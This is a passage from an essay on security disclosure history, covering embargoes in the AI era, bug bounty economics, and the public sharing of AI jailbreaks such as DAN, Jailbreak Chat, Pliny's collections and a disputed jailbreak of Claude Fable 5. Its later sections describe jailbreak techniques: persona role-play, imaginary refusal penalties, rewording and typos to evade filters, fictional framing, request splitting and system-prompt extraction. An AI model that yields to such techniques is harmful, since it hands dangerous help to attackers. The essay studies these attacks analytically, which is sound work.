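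Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. He thought the law covered sending harmful code to a computer, but probably not giving a talk. The authority dropped the case that autumn, and the students agreed to help it improve the system. When four local teenagers presented a new attack on the Boston cards at DEF CON in 2023, the authority invited them to explain it and did not sue.

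In both cases the plaintiffs kept little secret and drew a lot of unwanted publicity. Legal threats could still silence researchers who got no press coverage. Schneier's 2001 newsletter mentions Niels Ferguson, who had broken Intel's encryption for digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under the DMCA. Intel called his attack theoretical, and without the details customers could not judge who was right.

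### Embargoes when AI finds the same flaws

All these deadlines are based on the assumption that the finder has a head start on attackers. If an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw within 90 days, the vendor has time to write a patch. By 2026, researchers were finding so many vulnerabilities with language models that some maintainers of open-source software no longer believed finders had that head start.

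Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, began the dispute on the oss-security mailing list in April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) said he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He also worried that AI companies might train on the reports people pasted into chatbots. In a second message, he added that his team was handling so many private reports that accidents kept breaking its embargoes, which could last up to 90 days. He said more people could help if the reports were public.

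Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, because a model that finds a bug for a defender can find it for an attacker. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, also agreed, writing that embargoes "now play against security" by leaving users exposed while nothing happens. He argued that someone without access to the best model could run a small one several times and would only take longer. Tarreau had begun to release fixes immediately, after removing unneeded details from the accompanying notes. Alan Coopersmith (2026) found similar views among the maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses.

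The case for embargoes rested partly on how much it cost to find a flaw. Greg Dahlman (2026) asked whether the finder had used a small model on a cheap desktop computer or had spent tens of thousands of dollars on a powerful one. An attacker can easily repeat the cheap search but may never attempt the expensive one. Dahlman also argued that AI was speeding up finding flaws more than fixing them, so abandoning embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. Stanley's colleagues told him that new information took about six months to reach a public model through training, which was longer than his longest embargo. That answers Stanley's worry about training data but not Bachmeyer's about rediscovery, since a second researcher can find the flaw in the source code without seeing the first report.

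The Linux kernel developers had evidence that different people were finding the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in May that any security bug found by AI should count as public. Tom's Hardware reported that he later called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were running the same tools on the same code and sending in duplicates. *Security bugs*, a page in the kernel documentation, now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, since several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. It also says that the finder should not publish a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, and should send it only if the maintainers ask.

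This rule is close to Culp's distinction between discussing a flaw and supplying the exploit, except that Culp wanted the discussion to wait for a patch. The rule may protect users less than it would have in 2001, because an attacker who reads the public report may not need the finder's reproducer. According to the same documentation, AI tools can often write one themselves.

Joshua Peisach (2026) objected that even if anyone could find a bug, not everyone knew about it. He cited Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that had a website before it had a patch. A researcher posting as ROI AI (2026) also objected. He had reported a dozen problems to OpenStack and said nobody had called any of them duplicates. When OpenStack made one of his reports public, he wrote that he would not have sent it had he known it would be made public. He was also using language models to search public bug reports and code reviews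 for hints about unpatched flaws, and found that openness made the search easier.

The kernel team's duplicates are good evidence that secrecy is failing for heavily studied code, but they don't show that it fails for less popular programs or for flaws that take an extensive search to find. Stanley did not abandon embargoes, but he decided to keep reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful about what they told public AI services during one.

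### The six Windows flaws of 2026

Coordination also requires the finder to be willing to cooperate. In April 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who had fallen out with Microsoft, began publishing Windows vulnerabilities without warning the company. The researcher released six, each with working exploit code posted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. According to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more*, attackers had used the first three in real intrusions by late May.

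In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft called such releases "never justifiable" and said they put customers at unnecessary risk. It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft did not say that the researcher was one of these enablers, but a finder could easily read the statement as a threat. Microsoft also promised to accept reports from anyone, regardless of past dealings.

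Jericho (2026), in *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please*, objected that Microsoft had called coordinated disclosure "the industry standard" when researchers are free to choose otherwise. An ISO standard exists, but it addresses vendors and does not bind researchers. Jericho also noticed that Microsoft was again complaining that someone had not disclosed flaws "responsibly", 16 years after giving up the word. His criticism of the language is fair, but it does not excuse publishing working exploits before a patch, which Schneier had called irresponsible even while defending full disclosure. The researcher's GitHub account has since disappeared, but attackers had already copied the code.

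## Bug bounties for software flaws

Microsoft could not force Nightmare Eclipse to report Windows flaws privately. It could only make private reporting more attractive, which vendors usually do by paying for reports. Vendors had often treated vulnerability reports as an insult or a threat. Bug bounties turned reporting into paid work with listed prices, and let vendors attach conditions to the money, including that the researcher stay silent.

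### Netscape and the first brokers

In October 1995 the browser maker Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security bugs in a test version of Navigator 2.0. Few companies copied the idea. Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape's browser project, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of bounties (Fisher, 2021). Lucas Adamski, Mozilla's director of security engineering, recalled an internal debate about paying volunteers who found flaws when those who wrote features got nothing. One difference was that flaws already had an underground market, while unrequested features had no buyers.

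By then a security company, iDefense, was buying flaws in other companies' products. It recruited sellers by emailing people who had published advisories on Bugtraq and a similar list. iDefense reported each flaw to the vendor and gave its own customers early warning. In July 2005 TippingPoint, a maker of network security equipment, launched a competitor, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI). According to EDUCAUSE's *Offering a Bounty for Security Bugs*, TippingPoint told vendors about flaws and updated its own products to protect its customers until a patch came out. eWEEK (2005) reported that iDefense immediately doubled what it paid for flaws. Both companies profited from advance notice, which Levy had mocked CERT/CC for selling.

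The brokers also saw researchers independently find the same flaws. Pedram Amini, who worked for both, remembered three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same bug at about the same time. Buying a flaw and having it fixed could therefore stop an attacker who had already found it from using it.

### "No More Free Bugs"

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) paid $10,000 for the flaw that won the first Pwn2Own, a 2007 hacking contest at the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver. Contestants attacked a MacBook, which the winner kept. The conference's founder, Dragos Ruiu, started the contest after Apple's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to a speaker who planned to discuss Apple vulnerabilities.

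Charlie Miller, who won Pwn2Own four times, once prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser and then learned that each contestant could win only once per contest. He saw nothing to gain from reporting the second flaw to Apple, so he kept it and won with it the following year, though anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

At CanSecWest in 2009, Miller took the microphone while Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs". They objected to doing unpaid work that vendors' own employees did for a salary. Critics called them extortionists. Miller said many researchers stopped reporting flaws, but after about nine months he decided the protest had backfired. Fewer reports led to fewer patches, which made the software look safer to customers, who could count patches but could not measure security directly.

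### Google, Facebook and Microsoft

In 2010, Google started paying researchers who reported flaws in Chromium, the open-source basis of its Chrome browser, and it soon extended the offer to its websites. Chris Evans, who led Chrome security, told Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that Google put no restrictions on publication: "Money wasn't used to buy silence". Google encouraged researchers to write up interesting flaws, credited them in Chrome's release notes, and let them talk to the engineers responsible for the code. It also paid bonuses for creative research and for reports that included a patch.

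Facebook's experience shows how much a bounty could add to professional testing. Security firms hired by the company had carried out 52 tests in a year and found about 80 vulnerabilities. Alex Rice, who worked on Facebook's security team, felt confident enough to open a bounty on a Friday in 2011. By Monday morning, the company had about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Microsoft took longer. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerability information while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, a security strategist at Microsoft, had to change her superiors' minds without openly contradicting him. Evans gave her an embarrassing example when Google paid $5,000 for a Windows flaw because an attack on Chrome had used it. Moussouris first got approval for a $200,000 prize for new defenses, after pointing out that Microsoft's marketing department spent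 more than $100,000 on a single conference party. Microsoft began paying for certain kinds of attack in 2013.

### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the Pentagon

Casey Ellis got the idea for Bugcrowd on a trip to Melbourne, where he asked companies why they didn't invite anyone on the internet to hack them. They said they did not trust hackers, might not be able to fix everything the hackers found, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Bugcrowd and its competitor HackerOne, both founded in 2012, offered to handle these problems. Rice started HackerOne with three Dutch security testers who had found a flaw at each of 100 technology companies and struggled to get most of them to accept a report. HackerOne takes a commission on each reward, according to eWEEK's *HackerOne Co-Founder Details the Value of Bug Bounty Programs*.

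In 2016 HackerOne ran Hack the Pentagon, the US federal government's first bug bounty, on some of the Defense Department's public websites. More than 1,400 people took part, some as young as 14, and submitted 138 valid reports. The program cost about $150,000, half of which went to bounties (The New Inquiry's *Hackers Gonna Hack*). The average bounty was roughly $540 per valid report. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said hiring an outside firm in the normal way would have cost more than $1 million. The two services aren't quite equivalent, because a firm can be told to check a whole system, while bounty hunters look wherever they expect to find something.

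### From scope to payment

A typical program works like this:

1. The vendor publishes its scope, meaning the products people may test and the methods they may use, along with a reward for each level of severity. It usually includes a safe harbor.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately, often with a proof of concept that demonstrates it.
3. Staff at the vendor or the platform triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw, and check that it is in scope and that nobody has reported it before.
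4. They rate its severity, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10.
5. The vendor pays the first person to submit a valid report. Anyone who independently finds the same flaw later usually gets nothing.
6. The vendor fixes the flaw, and the researcher may publish if the rules allow it.

Dai Zovi thought the published offer mattered as much as the money. Someone who reported a flaw uninvited risked a lawsuit and had no lawyer. Bounty programs invited reports under written terms, and researchers could estimate in advance whether the work was worth 10 hours or 1,000.

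### Why a bounty can be lower than a broker's price

Some private buyers want flaws to remain unfixed. The broker Zerodium sold exploits to governments and published its price list. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, had earlier founded VUPEN, which sent teams to Pwn2Own. In January 2019, Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a way to take lasting control of an iPhone remotely without its owner touching anything. That August, Apple announced a top bounty of $1 million for a similar attack, and it doubled that amount in 2025. These are advertised maximums, and brokers rarely reveal what they pay.

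*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) summarizes Luca Allodi's research on underground exploit markets. Allodi found that prices there were comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties, and that new exploits were slow to appear.

Adamski said underground buyers might pay $10,000, $100,000 or more, but they were "paying for something very different". They wanted a reliable attack and exclusive use of it. Mozilla needed only the flaw, so the finder could skip the laborious work of building an attack. Dai Zovi warned that anyone who sells to criminals becomes an accomplice, possibly of organized criminals who kill people. A researcher who accepts a bounty, however, can put the discovery on a résumé.

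Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, express this trade-off mathematically. Researchers and attackers race to find a severe flaw. A researcher who gets there first receives a bounty *p* and a gain in reputation worth *r*; an attacker can expect an illicit gain *W*, which already allows for the chance of failing to make money from the flaw. Each side also has a cost of searching, *c*<sub>r</sub> for researchers and *c*<sub>a</sub> for attackers. The two search equally hard when

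(*p* + *r*) / *c*<sub>r</sub> = *W* / *c*<sub>a</sub>.

If an attacker and a researcher have the same costs, the bounty only has to equal *W* minus *r*. For example, if the attacker can expect $100,000 (*W*) and the researcher values the recognition at $40,000 (*r*), a $60,000 bounty is enough. A smaller bounty still improves the odds that a researcher finds the flaw first.

Paying more may not bring in many more reports. Sridhar and Ng used more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programs and found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to bounty size. Moussouris came to a similar view about the most difficult flaws, estimating that only a few thousand people in the world could find them at any one time. She thought better tools for judging whether a bug is exploitable would help defenders more than higher prices.

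### What vendors and hunters get

Gal-Or and colleagues found that whenever a bounty is workable, it raises the vendor's expected profit. A bounty makes a researcher more likely to find a severe flaw before an attacker does, and it replaces part of a possible large loss with a limited payment. It also gives the vendor control over publication, because only people who report privately get paid. These results come from a model that assumes, among other things, that attackers and researchers never switch sides. Facebook's 300 flaws in a weekend are better evidence that bounties find flaws professional testers miss.

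The vendor's interests can differ from its customers'. In a private program, which only invited researchers may join, the most profitable number of researchers to invite is always smaller than the expected number of attackers, but customers might prefer a larger group. Customers also may not know about a flaw while the vendor is fixing it, so they cannot take precautions. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that this period lengthens when a vendor has trouble keeping up with reports.

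*Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens's study for the research institute Data & Society, drew on more than 40 interviews and concluded that bounty programs depend on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems. Programs welcomed a diverse group of hackers but denied them the job security and access that a company's regular security staff have. The study's summary, quoted in *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022), calls this "piecework".

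Fisher notes that a significant number of professionals make a living from bounties, and public rewards can reach six figures. But the typical payment is far lower, and because programs pay only the first finder, many hours of competent work earn nothing. When the COVID-19 pandemic brought more people into bounty hunting, valid but duplicate reports rose disproportionately, which reduced what a hunter could expect to earn from finding a real flaw.

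### Paying for silence

Other bounty programs did buy researchers' silence, which is why Evans could boast that Google did not. In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, found that a malicious website could put a Mac user into a Zoom video call with the camera on. Zoom offered him a bounty through a private program whose terms would have stopped him from discussing the flaw even after Zoom fixed it. He turned the money down and published his findings after 90 days. Within days, Zoom and Apple removed the software responsible.

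Critics say that private programs with NDAs use the language of coordinated disclosure but leave out its final step, publication. By 2020, Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, and others were calling this a perversion of disclosure. She supports bounties, but thinks a company must first be able to handle the reports it receives. She told Lawfare that "nobody expects zero bugs" and that what matters is how an organization reacts to them. In *Report Launch*, a post introducing the Data & Society study, Stevens likewise described an industry that "encloses flaws".

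The platforms answer that many companies would not accept outside reports if they had to start with a public program. Ellis's prospective customers in Melbourne were afraid of doing so, and Rice said that even security companies launched programs and then could not cope with the volume of reports. HackerOne's general guidelines also provide for publication after a report is closed, although private programs can require their permission first.

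This is a good argument for inviting 20 researchers instead of 20,000. It also justifies an embargo while the vendor writes a patch and users install it. It does not justify a researcher's permanent silence about a flaw that no longer exists, which mainly protects the vendor's reputation and prevents other companies from checking for the same mistake.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Platforms had always received some worthless reports. Amini remembered iDefense paying for submissions that were little more than trolling, to show hackers that its offer was real. Language models made such reports very easy to write, but a person still had to spend time checking each one. Bugcrowd said its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. In January 2026 curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports.

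Other programs made it harder to submit reports. Immunefi limited new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earned a payment. Cantina required a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam but refunds if the report is an honest mistake. Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who mass-submit poor reports. The Node.js program on HackerOne stopped accepting reports from people with no track record.

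GitHub divided its program in two. From July 27, 2026, it reduced public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), and created a permanent invitation-only program that pays much more:

| Severity of flaw | Public reward | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
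| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for an invitation with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers may send up to four reports while they build a record, a limit that GitHub (2026) says is enough for someone with a genuine discovery.

Google went further on October 1 and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, for which it had paid between $100 and $31,337. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts reports about attacks on the software's supply chain and plans to announce a new format in early 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many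 reports*, contrasted the suspension with Google's praise for AI bug-finding during much of the year. The two positions are compatible because AI tools find real flaws when somebody checks their output before sending it. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

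Rules against spam can also drive away good researchers. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported exposed private keys and got no reward because the people checking its reports demanded proof that would have required an attack. Oyama and colleagues point out that such rules burden researchers but not attackers, who never submit a report. In their model's main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports cost nothing, this would raise the vendor's total costs by 9%, mostly because attackers would find more flaws first. The rules save money only if checking is expensive enough, and the break-even point is higher for vendors with more to lose from a breach. The model measures the burden of checking on its own scale, so GitHub and Google cannot use it to determine whether they have passed that point.

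OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and it raised its rewards again in November 2026. The base payment for an exceptional critical finding can still reach $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Ordinary rewards rose too, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Like GitHub, OpenAI pays extra to researchers with a good record, and it multiplies the reward for a high-quality report. Paying more now may make sense because, in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor's best response is a larger bounty if AI cuts the cost of searching more for attackers than for researchers. OpenAI's new rates cover security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, while AI companies pay for jailbreaks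 under separate schemes.

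## Public sharing of AI jailbreaks, from Reddit to Pliny the Liberator

People were posting jailbreaks for free well before AI companies began to pay for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users soon posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of it answering requests it was supposed to refuse. Anyone who could write a sentence could take part, even with no hacking experience.

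### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), came from a 22-year-old college student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. Users on a Reddit forum were showing one another how to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl". Walker told Business Insider that many were deliberately making "evil" versions. In December 2022, he asked ChatGPT to play DAN, a character who didn't have to follow ChatGPT's rules.

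His post rose to the top of the forum. The DAN prompt produced a theory that the CIA had killed President Kennedy, a prediction of the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control, and advice on pulling out someone's teeth as painfully as possible. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, credits a different user with the first guide to DAN, on December 15. But that user's post offered a "Human version of DAN", which suggests another version already existed.

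Within days the prompt began to fail. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking it. The company declined to comment, but it was updating the model every week. Redditors reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the result under a new number. According to Know Your Meme, DAN 2.0 appeared on December 16, DAN 3.0 on January 9 and DAN 5.0 on February 4. One user found that certain words in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character. When asking it to pretend was no longer enough, DAN 5.0's creator added a game with an imaginary penalty for refusing. A tweet about that version got almost 7,300 likes in a day. By February 6, users were wondering whether OpenAI had trained the model to resist the name DAN.

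Know Your Meme calls the new versions "patches", although users were repairing the exploit rather than the model. OpenAI's problem was harder to fix than the one Apple faced with JailbreakMe. Apple could fix how its browser handled an image file without removing anything its customers wanted, but OpenAI's customers wanted a chatbot that could play characters. "What makes them great is what makes them vulnerable," Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post. He said the model worked by predicting likely words, and a likely response to a threat is to give in.

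### Who the first jailbreakers were

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people during those first two months. They approached the most active posters first and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a marijuana farm. At least 24 were men, partly because eight of the 12 people approached who were not men declined to take part.

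Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Some also liked the attention, and one had written a tweet that 100,000 people saw. Others had a more serious purpose, including one who wanted to convince the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have AI under control, because "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Several doubted that the offensive language in the news stories was the worst danger. Misinformation and automated hacking were among the harms that interviewees mentioned most often.

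One interviewee estimated that the whole scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who picked up one another's ideas in group chats and varied them as in improvised comedy. They were careful about credit. A blogger who had written a popular collection of jailbreaks insisted on telling the researchers that other people had invented most of them. Members of companies' red teams also used Twitter to add to their collections of techniques. Only one interviewee had received a complaint about publishing jailbreaks, from a reader who thought it encouraged more of them.

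Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they chose interviewees who posted openly and were willing to talk to academics. The interviews explain why people share jailbreaks in public but reveal little about anyone who kept a method private to use it for a crime.

For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers asked 92 people with varied expertise to write jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people with no training in computing or language models could write effective ones, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to succeed more often.

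### Jailbreak Chat

In early 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat. He collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own, and let visitors submit more and vote on how well each worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that he compared getting past a refusal to unlocking the next level of a video game. Votes were useful because prompts went out of date. One prompt got the original ChatGPT to explain how to pick a lock but worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

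An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn or suspend users who kept breaking its rules, and might ban them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts on Twitter and wrote that the company was considering a bounty program, adding, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." AT&T had never welcomed phreaks in this way. Albert later went to work for Anthropic, much as Nicholas Allegra had attacked the iPhone and then interned at Apple.

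### How far the prompts spread and how well they worked

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

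These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. But 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. Most families were small and short-lived. On average, two accounts shared each of these over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the 11 largest. Yet a sample of prompts from the smaller, less popular families worked almost as well as prompts from the large ones.

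A new family of jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-collection websites about 23 days later. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another not to post it where companies might notice. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of newly shared jailbreaks were on these websites. Some users had begun to package a prompt with a model, so visitors didn't have to copy it.

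To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers had GPT-4 generate 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and checked them by hand. They asked each question five times with each of 55 prompts from the large families. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the restricted subjects included political campaigning and legal advice, which it rarely refused. Jailbreaks had a clearer effect on questions about illegal activity. The model answered 5% of these without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and all of them with the best.

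The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average prompt, large families | Best prompt, large families | Best prompt, smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

OpenAI had evidently strengthened its defenses between June and November. The November version would not even add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the old jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was detecting the jailbreak prompts. If so, it had blocked familiar wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Users who kept releasing new numbered versions of DAN had already discovered that changing the wording could get around the blocks. Random typing errors in 5% of the words raised the best large-family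 prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and errors in 10% raised it to 85.7%.

These percentages measure how often the model answered the question, not whether an answer was accurate enough to help someone commit a crime.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Publicly posted jailbreaks seem to work much less often on newer models. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports average success rates of 2.8% for attacks first found on Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Discord was the first known source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks. Attacks from Discord worked more often on Anthropic's Claude models (3.9%) than on OpenAI's (1.6%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023 because the models and tests were different. Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

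Experts can succeed even when posted prompts have low success rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. The institute's testers had privileged access before the model's release, which a Discord user wouldn't have.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs that jailbreaks were becoming more sophisticated. They collected 2.2 million conversations from public chatbots, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations and two hacking events at DEF CON, and analyzed about 104,000 of them. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and found a negligible difference in 33 of 36 comparisons. Users' messages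 did not become more complex over time, while the models' answers became less toxic. The researchers concluded that the supposed arms race was limited by what people can naturally think up.

Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's words and the model's answer as toxic. An exchange of insults could qualify, while a polite request for help making a dangerous chemical might not. Most of the fall in toxicity also came in a single month, June 2023, which they attribute to an update of the models. Their results are better evidence about how ordinary users behave than about the most dangerous jailbreaks. They also worry that academics could upset the balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than users would invent.

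### Reddit closes its largest jailbreak forum

The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the site's normal operation, and some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

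The Star (2025) describes a more troubling use of the forum. WIRED reporters found that one user had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, and that another had supplied an AI-generated fake. Reddit removed both after WIRED alerted it. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibited such images and that it had banned the forum, though The Star's account does not establish that the fakes caused the ban. The fakes do show that a jailbreak forum could harm people who had never used a chatbot.

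At about the same time, the social network X, whose users can also use the chatbot Grok, changed its terms of service to prohibit jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. The new terms took effect on January 15, 2026, and X could close the accounts of people who broke them. Prosecutors had charged phreaks and a publisher with crimes, whereas AI jailbreakers lost a forum and risked losing their accounts.

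PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were already moving to Discord. The ban may have made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, but it also made them harder for AI companies to see. A company can read a new jailbreak on an open forum the same day as everyone else. It can take much longer when the people sharing a method want to keep it quiet, as with the family of prompts that stayed on Discord for months.

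### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known public jailbreaker, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, drew public attention to X's new terms. Soon after a company releases a new model, often on the same day, Pliny typically announces a jailbreak on X, with screenshots as proof. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* calls these races to jailbreak new models an established pattern across several companies and model generations, with the claims and the disputes about them now as predictable as the launches.

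Pliny also maintains open collections on GitHub. One, L1B3RT4S, contains jailbreak prompts for many companies' models. Another, CL4R1T4S, contains what are said to be system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. People have been extracting system prompts since at least February 2023, when Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions and its code name, Sydney. Pliny defends the second collection on grounds of transparency, arguing that people can't judge a model's answers without knowing what its maker told it to do. That is a reasonable argument for publishing system prompts, but it doesn't justify publishing a method for getting dangerous instructions from a model, because users learn nothing from it about how the company has shaped the answers they ordinarily receive.

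### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved users. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 had extra classifiers to block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. Within days, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5.

SecurityWeek reported that Pliny described using several AI agents together and claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that the methods included fictional framing, disguised characters and breaking sensitive requests into smaller pieces.

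Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. According to VPNCentral's summary of Anthropic's answer, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and others contained general information that was already public. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that anyone had gotten past its strongest safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. It has not confirmed that the system prompt is genuine.

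Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took Pliny's side in two sentences, stating that users had been promised a model that couldn't create cyberattacks and that the restriction "was bypassed within days". But Pliny and Anthropic defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted any answer that the model should have refused, while Anthropic counted only dangerous answers that its classifiers should have stopped. Getting past the classifiers only within their safety margin would therefore count as a jailbreak under Pliny's definition but not under Anthropic's.

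Anthropic's test is better for judging how much danger the public was in, but Anthropic applied it to its own product, using records that outsiders could not inspect. Screenshots are weak evidence too, since readers can't tell which model produced an answer or what the jailbreaker left out. Full transcripts would help settle the matter, but if Pliny was right, they would contain the information the safeguards were meant to block. Checking claims had been easier for Bugtraq's subscribers, because an administrator could run a published exploit on a spare machine and see whether it worked.

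Matthias Urlichs, a reader of Schneier's blog, thought the episode meant little either way. He wrote that Pliny had jailbroken nearly every model but had apparently needed many tricks and experience that hardly anyone else had. This is a fair point about attacks that coordinate several agents, which are harder to copy than a DAN prompt, but it may not stay true for long. The first iPhone jailbreak for Windows users took 74 steps, and a few months later people could jailbreak a phone by visiting a website.

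On June 12, US government export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until July 1, but a different jailbreak report prompted that decision.

### Withholding a universal jailbreak

On July 24, 2026, the finder of a claimed universal jailbreak decided to withhold it for a disclosure period instead of posting it immediately. The decision departed from the jailbreaking community's habit of publishing first and was close to what software researchers had done since the early 2000s.

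The case for delaying publication is stronger for a universal jailbreak than for a prompt like DAN, because one method could unblock everything from malware to chemistry. A delay gives the company time to train its classifiers on the method. But the company may learn to recognize only some versions of the attack, as OpenAI apparently had by November 2023. If so, publishing the method after the delay could still help attackers, who would only need to vary it. Until the method is published, nobody outside the company can check whether the jailbreak is as broad as its finder claims.

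### Phreaks, crackers and jailbreakers

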